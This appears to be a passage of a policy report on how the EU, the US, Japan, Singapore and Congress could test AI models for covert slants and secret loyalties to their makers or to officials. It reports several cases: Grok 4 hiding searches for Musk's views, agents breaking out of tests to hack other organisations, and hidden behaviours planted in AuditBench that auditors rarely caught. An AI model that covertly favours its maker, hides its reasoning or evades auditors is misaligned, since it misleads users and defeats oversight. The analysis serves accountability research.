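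The Constitution limits how far the government can use grants and contracts to control speech. In a 2013 case about grants for fighting HIV, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made recipients adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could control the work it funded but could not use the money to control what the groups said elsewhere. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the court held that the Constitution protects government contractors from losing their contracts in retaliation for their speech.

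Trump's order covers how a developer built the model, as well as how the model behaves for an agency. Since a company usually trains one model for all its customers, a condition on training could change the answers everybody gets. GSA's March draft reduced this risk because its tests applied to the system "as deployed and configured for government users". A company could then give federal staff a version with special instructions without changing its public assistant.

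A rule requiring every chatbot to be politically neutral would be much harder to defend. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned state laws on how social media companies moderate posts, and the majority rejected the idea that a state could override a private company's editorial choices to improve the ideological balance. A court might apply the same reasoning to a developer that decides how its assistant should discuss rent control. But this is not settled. In a 2025 case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge said she was not yet prepared to hold that a model's output was speech.

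Commercial slants are easier to regulate than political ones, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising and courts are more tolerant of rules that make sellers disclose plain facts. The government could probably require a company to disclose that an airline had paid for its chatbot's recommendation, but it would struggle to make the company label the chatbot left-wing, because the company could reasonably dispute that.

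The administration has tried to connect the two areas of law. On the same day as Vought's memo, Trump signed another order telling the Federal Trade Commission to explain when state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs" conflict with the federal ban on deception. According to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026), the theory is that a state that makes a developer reduce bias may be forcing it to deceive its customers. Commentators call the theory untested. It is also hard to reconcile with the administration's own policy framework of March 2026, which, as Smith notes, warns against "coercing AI providers to alter content based on ideological agendas".

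None of this law stops the institute from measuring the slant of American models and publishing what it finds, because the government is free to speak too. The risk begins when officials use the findings to threaten developers. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials cannot coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing views the officials dislike. Developers would have some reason to fear such coercion. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026) reports that the administration has already told agencies to stop using Claude during a dispute over limits on its use. A company that scored poorly for neutrality might change its public assistant to please the White House, without telling users about the new slant.

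## The EU, Japan and Singapore: remits that include manipulation or bias

Britain and the United States could have given their institutes a wider remit. In the EU, companies that develop the most advanced models must check whether those models could manipulate people harmfully, as well as whether they could help with weapons or hacking. The European Commission's AI Office enforces this duty. The institutes of Japan and Singapore treat bias as part of AI safety. But there is no public sign that any of these three bodies has caught a model covertly favouring a product, a political view or its maker's boss.

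### How the EU defines harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act makes these companies assess and reduce "systemic risks". A systemic risk must come from the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on them.

The details are in a code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to its safety and security chapter to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation.

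The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions. A model might do this through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition emphasises long conversations and influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect, so it fits a covert slant well.

Signatories must also consider ten tendencies that could make a model dangerous. One is to use its abilities in harmful ways, such as to manipulate or deceive. Others are to show discriminatory bias, and to produce misinformation or "obscure sources of information". That last phrase could describe the version of Grok 4 that searched for Elon Musk's opinions and hid those searches from software developers and their customers.

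No item on the list mentions favouring a product, a party or a person. The closest is "misalignment with human intent", but a model that plays down a chief executive's lawsuits on his orders is doing what he intended. The list is not exhaustive, so a company could add favouritism, but one that had ordered the favouritism is unlikely to do so.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies must identify other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights besides the four named ones. The Code's examples include risks to democratic processes and freedom of expression, and risks from the concentration of power. A secret loyalty could count as a concentration-of-power risk even if the model never manipulated anybody, for instance if it gave better advice to the person it served than to his rivals.

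### Which of the three slants would qualify

The AI Act also bans some manipulative practices outright, and has done so since February 2025. The ban applies to finished AI products, whether or not they use one of the most advanced models. A regulator has to show that:

- the product used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- these appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision
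- people made, or were meant to make, a decision that they would not otherwise have made
- significant harm followed or was reasonably likely to follow.

The three invented assistants would probably fare as follows.

| Slant | Harmful manipulation under the Code? | Within the ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Puts its maker's phones first | Probably not, unless it actively persuades a very large number of buyers | Rarely, because the harm is small |
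| Argues quietly against rent control | Yes, if deliberate and on a large scale | Unlikely |
| Plays down its chief executive's lawsuits | Only if it misleads a large audience or powerful people | Unlikely |

An assistant that only lists its maker's phone first would be unlikely to meet the Code's definition, since position alone barely affected what readers in Salvi's study chose. A company that told its assistant to persuade its millions of users would come much closer to distorting behaviour on a large scale.

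Even then, somebody who buys a slightly worse phone has not suffered much. Under the Act's preamble, damage to people's financial interests counts as harm, but ordinary, lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself. The ban fits the payday lenders in Maier's experiment much better, because a person in financial distress who takes an expensive loan can lose a lot. The consumer and competition laws described earlier are more suitable for phones.

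The assistant that argues against rent control is the clearest case under the Code, if somebody slanted it on purpose. It changes users' beliefs in a way they cannot easily detect, and it could reach a whole electorate. Suppose ten million voters use it and one in 50 asks it about rent control before a referendum. If it changes the votes of one in 25 of those who ask, 8,000 people switch sides and the margin moves by 16,000, which could decide only a close vote. The definition gives no figure for a "large population", so the AI Office would have to decide whether 200,000 conversations are enough.

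An accidental slant is a poor fit, because something nobody planned is hard to call strategic. The ban is unlikely to apply to either kind of political slant. A regulator would have to identify a decision that people made because of the assistant and show that it significantly harmed them or somebody else, and a changed opinion about rent control is not a harm of that kind.

Whether the Code covers the third assistant depends on who is asking. A few journalists who read one sentence with little detail about a chief executive's lawsuits are not a large population. But the Code's definition also covers "high-stakes decision-makers". If the assistant misled a minister who was deciding whether to give the company a contract, or the officials investigating its boss, a handful of conversations might be enough. So some of the loyalties that the Code covers most clearly are also among the hardest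 to find, because they might appear in very few conversations.

### Who signed and who does the testing

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers manipulation. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), xAI announced this on 31 July 2025, three weeks after releasing the version of Grok that looked up Musk's opinions.

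Meta has not signed the Code, complaining that it would hold back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports. DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models the American institute tested for Chinese state narratives, are not on the list of signatories either. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

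The Code leaves most of the work to developers, who identify the risks, test their own models and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. With some exceptions, they must also bring in independent evaluators before releasing a model. Under the Code, these evaluators should get much of what an auditor would need to find a slant: the system prompt and relevant training data where appropriate, access to the model's internal activity, and enough time (at least 20 business days for most risks). The developer may not store or analyse their test questions without permission, which would make it harder to train the next version to pass.

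Evaluations must also match the model's expected use, including its tools. That would have helped with Grok 4, whose behaviour depended on web search. But the chapter covers models, not finished products, and companies have to consider the surrounding software only as far as they can reasonably foresee it. Evaluators could therefore miss an instruction added after launch, unless the company treated the change as a reason for a new assessment.

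One exception could let a slant through, because a company doesn't need outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks, and the company must know of no difference in the model's tendencies that would materially increase the risk. An update that accidentally made an assistant lean against rent control could meet both conditions. The company itself claims the exception, though it could not do so honestly if the slant were deliberate and serious enough to raise the risk.

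Samwald and colleagues also tell companies to check their training data for tampering and to run background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to an unreleased model. Both measures would help against a rogue engineer or a foreign agent, but would do little about a chief executive who ordered the tampering himself. This is because the Code, like the British institute's research agenda, mostly treats the company as the potential victim.

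### How developers test for manipulation

Tests for harmful manipulation are still new. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) found in *Bench-2-CoP* that companies rely heavily on established benchmarks not designed to measure the risks in the Code.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes Google's own method for measuring how often a model uses manipulative cues and how this affects people. Google DeepMind (2026), the company's AI laboratory, compared participants who had no AI with others who talked to a model under explicit or less explicit steering. It says it bases its tests of models including Gemini 3 Pro on such evaluations, and it has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework.

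This is a serious attempt to measure something difficult, but the threshold concerns models that somebody could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour. Like the British institute's experiments, it does not address whether Gemini already favours Google. Counting manipulative cues might also miss a slant, because Fisher's slanted models differed from the neutral one mainly in emphasis.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

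Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had powers that the British and American institutes lack. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models even before their release, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The larger figure applies, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

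Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office also oversees products that a company builds on its own model, which should include ChatGPT and Grok. For these it can inspect the company's premises and interview people, so if it suspected that a chief executive had ordered a slant, it could look for the order as well as its effects. Businesses that build on a company's model can complain to the office. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the office has also launched a tool for whistleblowers, which an engineer who had seen such an order could use.

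So far the office has used its powers mainly to ask questions. It sent its first formal requests in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, or the 29th according to Mondaq. Some requests were about safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

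Since then, AI agents that broke out of their tests have taken up most of its attention. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. In November the Commission sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that it always starts by requesting information but could also open investigations.

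None of these inquiries is about manipulation, as far as the Commission has described them, and the Commission has not announced that it has evaluated any model for manipulation. The answers about outside evaluations might contain relevant results, since signatories have to assess manipulation along with the other three risks, but the answers are not public. The EU's best-known case about Grok is about sexualised images, and the Commission opened it in January 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

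It would be unfair to make much of this after only four months. Agents that hack other companies are an urgent problem, and the office is preparing to test for manipulation. In 2025 the Commission opened a €9 million tender for help assessing systemic risks, with a separate contract for harmful manipulation, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). In the tender notice, *artificial intelligence act*, the European Commission asks for risk scenarios, thresholds and new evaluation tools that will be private to the Commission. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* says that FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, will be a subcontractor and will try to provoke models into manipulation.

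etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was still building secure facilities where it could test models itself. A taskforce of signatories, which the AI Office chairs, has discussed how companies should identify scenarios for harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

In the meantime, the EU depends heavily on what companies report about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil society groups and their supporters asking EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims. One way would be to place independent evaluators inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on this in January 2027, where they will discuss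 whether evaluators should see training data and internal records, and when a company may delay or redact the evaluators' findings. The redaction rules could matter as much as the access for exposing a model's loyalty to its maker's chief executive.

### Japan and Singapore

Japan's institute published a guide to evaluating AI safety in September 2024. Its ten matters to check include the prevention of misinformation, disinformation and manipulation, as well as fairness and inclusion. A Japanese company that followed the guide would have a reason to ask whether its assistant steers people's choices, whereas the British institute has been instructed in a ministerial letter not to focus on bias. But the guide is only advice for organisations that evaluate their own systems. It doesn't report results for any model, and the institute can't make anyone follow it.

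Singapore has tested language models for cultural bias. In late 2024 its media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran a contest in which people from nine Asian countries tried to provoke biased answers from four models. The models came from Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and the national research programme AI Singapore. Participants drew out stereotypes about matters such as gender, ethnicity and religion, in regional languages as well as English.

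The contest found actual bias, and its choice of participants was sensible. Somebody from Jakarta or Hanoi will notice an insult that a tester in Washington would miss, and the American institute's results for Kimi K2 Thinking show how much a slant can depend on the language. But stereotypes are a different fault from a covert slant, because they don't usually serve a company or its boss. The participants were also trying to provoke the models, so the contest showed more about what the models could be led to produce than about what they tend to produce in ordinary use.

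An institute with a wide remit may still test only a narrow range of risks. In July 2025 the international network of institutes published its third joint testing exercise, on AI agents. The EU's AI Office contributed by helping to run the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

### Whether the testers have faced charges of political bias

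The testers with wider remits do not seem to have faced prominent accusations of political bias. This is only mildly reassuring, because none of them has published a finding that would provoke one. Singapore could report ethnic stereotypes without taking sides between parties, because hardly anybody defends such stereotypes as a political position. Japan's guide does not name any offenders.

The EU is more exposed to American pressure. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, describes growing criticism of its digital rules from the Trump administration. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under competition rules, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A ruling that an American chatbot was manipulating European voters would probably cause a bigger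 dispute than this one over money and markets, however good the evidence.

The AI Office would also face a conflict of interest. It belongs to the Commission, which proposes the EU's laws and has its own political aims. AuditBench includes scepticism about AI regulation among its planted hidden behaviours. If the office found the same slant in a popular American assistant, it would be accusing a company of manipulating people against rules that the office enforces.

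## Proposals for a tester outside the executive

A government tester may not want to find that a model favours the government. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman make this argument about the United States in *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. They want Congress to have its own tester.

### The argument in steps

Much of the American government now relies on a handful of models. In August 2025 the General Services Administration signed agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and congressional offices mostly use the same commercial products as the public. When a staff member asks one of these assistants for policy options, it has to list one first, so a small tilt can influence many decisions at once. In military use, a model secretly loyal to someone might overlook intelligence that incriminates them.

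The executive branch has good reason to catch a model that is loyal to its developer or to a foreign power. Dillingham and colleagues write that the American institute, the National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies' own testers "can and should" test for favouritism towards developers. But these testers have no incentive to look for a model that is loyal to the political leaders they answer to.

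The executive also has a lot of power over developers. The Commerce Department, which houses the institute, controls export licences for the chips that developers need. The Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies in 2025, worth up to $200 million each, and the Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission can bring antitrust cases. A company may slant its model without being asked if it thinks a friendlier model will win it contracts or faster approval.

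The access that lets officials check a model also makes it easier for them to shape it. Suppose the institute tells a developer which of its model's answers about the president failed a test for bias. The developer then knows which answers the administration dislikes and can train the next version to avoid them. Dillingham and colleagues call evaluation "dual-use" for this reason.

They therefore want Congress to set up a tester in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, or in a new body with similar protection. A version of the essay in the foundation's newsletter suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment instead. The tester would have a legal right to test the models that government staff use, and would check that those models were loyal to the law above any official. It would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public.

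### How well the premises hold

Dillingham and colleagues are only partly right that the executive's evaluations are classified. NIST describes the institute's job as leading unclassified evaluations, and has published several. But the June 2026 order on advanced AI created a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) points out that the director of the NSA, not a civilian body such as NIST, decides which models the order covers. The government has also kept its framework for reviewing new models private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). An unclassified evaluation must also be published to expose a slant to the public.

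The institute also has less of a role than the essay implies, since its remit mentions covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems.

The executive also does not always have "every incentive" to catch such a model. A department that has given a chatbot to three million staff has some reason not to announce that the chatbot is slanted. The Pentagon kept Grok on its platform despite a detailed complaint about the model's answers.

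The argument leaves out foreign institutes. The British institute tests American models before release, and its staff do not work for the American president. The EU's AI Office has legal powers to demand access. Either could check models for loyalty to American officials with less of a conflict of interest than an American agency, though the White House has influence over them too. It has reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute, and it could respond to an unwelcome finding in the same way.

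The last premise is that companies might welcome the tester. If an official pressed a company to plant a loyalty, the company could reply that somebody would detect it. At present this would be a bluff. On the best-concealed models in AuditBench, the automated investigator succeeded in only about 22 per cent of runs. But an official who wanted lasting influence would need the loyalty to survive many releases. If each release had an independent 22 per cent chance of exposure, the chance of exposure within four releases would be

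1 − (1 − 0.22)^4 ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because a loyalty that escapes a method once will often escape it again. It might still be high enough to put off a cautious company.

### What Murthy v. Missouri decided

Dillingham and colleagues cite *Murthy v. Missouri* as evidence that administrations pressure technology companies. During the pandemic, Biden's officials pressed social media companies to remove posts they considered misinformation. Biden accused Facebook of "killing people", and officials spoke publicly about antitrust action and changing Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued.

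A district court and the Fifth Circuit, an appeal court, concluded that this pressure was probably unconstitutional coercion. According to Rieders Travis' *Constitutional Law-Case and Controversy-Standing-Social Media*, the Fifth Circuit also held that the users had standing, a legal right to sue, because the companies had suppressed their posts and were likely to do so again.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. It held that the states and users lacked standing to seek an injunction (SCOTUSblog, *Murthy v. Missouri*). The majority saw no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the restrictions on the plaintiffs' posts (Howe, *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*). The majority also said the Fifth Circuit had "glossed over complexities in the evidence" by attributing every platform decision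 at least partly to the officials (Tech Policy Press, *Supreme Court Rejects Conspiracy Theory Behind Murthy v Missouri*).

The court therefore did not decide whether anyone had violated the Constitution. According to the Louisiana Attorney General, the three dissenting justices thought the officials' campaign was "blatantly unconstitutional".

In March 2026 the Trump administration settled the case. According to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, the agreement bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from coercing five social networks into removing content. Eric Schmitt, now a Republican senator, brought the case as Missouri's attorney general. The headline of his office's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case*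 (2026) claims that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans. But the government admitted no wrongdoing, according to Particle News' *Federal consent decree bars three agencies from coercing major platforms*. By then the defendants also answered to Trump, who had little reason to defend Biden's officials.

*Murthy* is therefore good evidence that officials press companies hard, but no court has issued a final ruling that this pressure was unlawful. The case was also about removing posts, not changing how a model answers.

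The reason the plaintiffs lost strengthens the argument for an outside tester. People whose posts disappear know that something has happened to them, but a voter whose chatbot leaves out a court ruling against the president would probably never find out, and would have even more trouble connecting the omission to an official. An audit could show that a new version treats the president differently from the last one, but proving that an official was responsible would still require documents or a witness. The settlement would not help this voter because it covers neither chatbots nor the Commerce Department.

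### What happened to agencies that dealt with disputed speech

The strongest argument against giving an institute this work is what happened to two other American agencies.

The Global Engagement Center was a State Department office that exposed foreign propaganda. It also funded outside groups, including the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that rated American news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation. Conservative publishers with bad ratings said the government was helping to drive away their advertisers. The center replied that its job was to counter foreign propaganda and that its grant had paid for work abroad. Congress let the center's legal authority lapse in December 2024, and the State Department closed its successor the following April.

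CISA protects American election systems from hackers. Around the 2020 election it also ran a web page correcting false rumours about voting, and forwarded state officials' reports of false posts to social media companies. It defended this by saying that the state officials had written the reports and the companies were free to ignore them. It also told the companies in its messages that it neither had nor wanted the power to remove posts. Critics thought a company could hardly treat a message from a federal security agency as a mere suggestion. In February 2025, under Trump, CISA put on leave staff who had worked on countering false election claims.

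The center had little work that its critics valued, and it no longer exists. CISA lost its work on false claims but kept its main job. Under the June 2026 order, it must help defend government computers and has a say in which AI models the government reviews early. An institute that mainly tests for weapons and hacking is more like CISA, so after a dispute over political slant it might lose its work on slant but survive. Two cases are not much evidence, though, and the Trump administration was also cutting many other agencies in 2025.

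CISA's case also suggests that institutes should handle political slants differently from security flaws. The British institute's practice of sharing its findings with developers is sensible when a model helps somebody make a toxin. With a political slant, it would mean an official privately telling a company to change its product's answers about politics, which is close to what the *Murthy* plaintiffs complained of. An institute would do better to publish its measurements to everyone at once and make no requests of the company. It could still be attacked, because the center got into trouble over published ratings.

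Congress could also protect the institute by giving it a firmer legal basis. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* urges Congress to authorise the institute, increase its funding and guard its mission against political turnover. This would make it harder for a new president to close the institute in a dispute over one report. But the proposal would also authorise the institute to carry out "the Administration's AI priorities". A tester with that duty is badly placed to check whether a model favours the administration.

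### Whether the GAO could do the job

The GAO is further from the president's control than any of the current testers. The president nominates its head, the comptroller general, but cannot dismiss them during their 15-year term. The GAO can already inspect federal agencies' records, which would help it find out which model versions their staff use and what instructions those versions have. Congress would probably have to pass a law before the GAO could make a company hand over a model's weights or training data.

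It could not order a company to correct a slant. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give executive powers to the comptroller general, because Congress can remove that official. The institutes also lack enforcement powers. In both cases, this matters less for a covert slant, because publishing the findings would expose it.

A party leader in Congress could benefit from a friendly model as much as a president could. Members of Congress also control the GAO's budget, and in 2025 a House committee proposed cutting it by about half. Congress went further with the Office of Technology Assessment, which it stopped funding in 1995. The GAO would therefore work better alongside the executive's testers than in place of them, since each could look for loyalties that the other had a reason to overlook.

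It would also need a standard for judging loyalty to the law. Some tests are easy to score. A tester could ask a model to summarise similar court rulings against several presidents, and check whether it treats the current one more gently. But the law itself is sometimes in dispute, for example over how far a president may refuse to spend money that Congress has approved. The GAO publishes its own legal opinions on that question, so as a tester it might mark a model down for disagreeing with them.

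### The other routes compared

Companies, states and the White House have all proposed other kinds of outside tester. The table compares them with a tester under Congress.

| Tester | Independence | Access | Publication | Are covert slants in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester under Congress (proposed) | From the president, but not from Congress | Whatever a new law grants | To Congress, and to the public where possible | Yes |
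| Auditor under Illinois's SB 315 | The company hires it, but neither may have a financial interest in the other | All necessary materials | A summary and a redacted report | No, apart from tampering with a model's weights |
| Auditor under California's AB 1405 | State registration and rules on conflicts of interest | Depends on the audit | The report goes to the company | Only if another law or the client asks |
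| Auditor under the White House accord | "Independent", but undefined | Not specified | Reports go to a committee of the board | Probably not |
| Evaluator embedded in a company | Depends on who appoints and pays them | Similar to an employee's | Depends on what the company may redact | If the agreement includes them |
| Academic or non-profit researcher | Good, apart from funding | Usually a customer's | Free to publish | Yes |

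Illinois has the only American law so far that requires outside audits of advanced AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the law covers "catastrophic risks", in which a model contributes to mass casualties or property damage by helping with weapons, carrying out an attack or escaping its developer's control. All three invented assistants fall well outside this definition.

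One part of the law might catch a planted loyalty. Developers must explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and the auditor checks that they follow their own rules. This could expose an engineer who secretly retrained a model, but it would be less likely to expose a chief executive, whose changes the company would probably regard as authorised.

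The auditor's independence is fairly well protected. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that payment cannot depend on the result and that the report must disclose any conflicts of interest. Publication is the weak point, because the company publishes a redacted copy and DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision that explicitly lets any state body read the full version. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). However, the attorney general may have to rely on the redacted copy to spot a problem.

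The Illinois audits may never happen, because the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would replace state laws of this kind with federal rules. Its co-author Jay Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November 2026 and said the bill could be part of a package ready for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The bill would require the largest developers to hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary by Amuse on X that criticises the bill, the GAO would examine the market for auditors every year, including the auditors' independence. It would not test models, which is the job Dillingham and colleagues have in mind for it.

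This arrangement would bring back the conflict of interest that an outside auditor is supposed to avoid. An auditor that reported that a model favoured the president would need the president's commerce secretary to renew its licence. The GAO's yearly review might reveal that the department was licensing only friendly firms. But the licensed auditors would probably not be looking for slants anyway. According to PolicyRisk, the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. An assistant that talked buyers into spending $1 billion too much on phones would cause financial loss but no property damage.

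California regulates the auditors rather than the models. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, and that a companion law, SB 813, sets out how outside organisations can check models against state law. *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version, says the register comes with minimum standards for audits under any state law. AB 1405 therefore doesn't require companies to be audited or specify what auditors should look for. An early version also had auditors send their reports to the company they had audited, according to LegiPlex. A hospital could still use the law by refusing to buy an assistant until a registered auditor had checked it for favouritism and the company had shared the report.

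The White House accord of September 2026 is vaguer. Six companies agreed to monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and to have an outside auditor check that this monitoring works, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The word "like" means the monitoring could also cover slants, but the companies decide whether it does. They will meet to set their own standards, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they have no common auditor or testing method.

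Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may be an auditor or what independence requires. A firm could help design a company's controls and then certify them, or agree to a narrow audit that customers mistake for a general endorsement. Desai's firm sells AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right that these definitions are missing. A company could truthfully advertise a clean audit that covered only hacking risks, even if its assistant argued against rent control.

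The accord could help in one way with a model loyal to the boss, because the auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, which could in theory overrule the chief executive. This is less reassuring at a company whose chief executive also controls the board.

Evaluators embedded in a company, which the European Commission is considering, would have the best chance of finding a loyalty deliberately built into a model. If they could read the training data, the standing instructions and the record of who approved each change, they might find the order to build it in, which test questions cannot reveal. They might also notice if the company had changed a model to please an official. But they would depend on the company's cooperation and work every day beside the people they might have to accuse. Their contract would need to mention slants explicitly, protect them from dismissal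 over an unwelcome finding, and stop the company from redacting that finding merely because it was embarrassing.

Academic and non-profit researchers can already look for any slant they like, and they have produced much of the best evidence on political and commercial slants. They can test the public version of a model without permission and publish what they find. They are much less likely to find a loyalty that someone has hidden well. Dillingham and colleagues point out that in Anthropic's auditing game, the team that could only question the model was the one that failed to discover its goal. Outside researchers also make mistakes. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to design tests that measure what their designers intend.

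Dillingham and colleagues want this work to start now, partly because a company that later shut researchers out would attract attention. But the government can also put pressure on universities, since many depend on federal grants. Stanford University greatly reduced its Internet Observatory in 2024, after lawsuits and a congressional investigation into its research on election rumours. Researchers who plan to report that a chatbot favours a president would be wise to get some of their funding from outside the United States.
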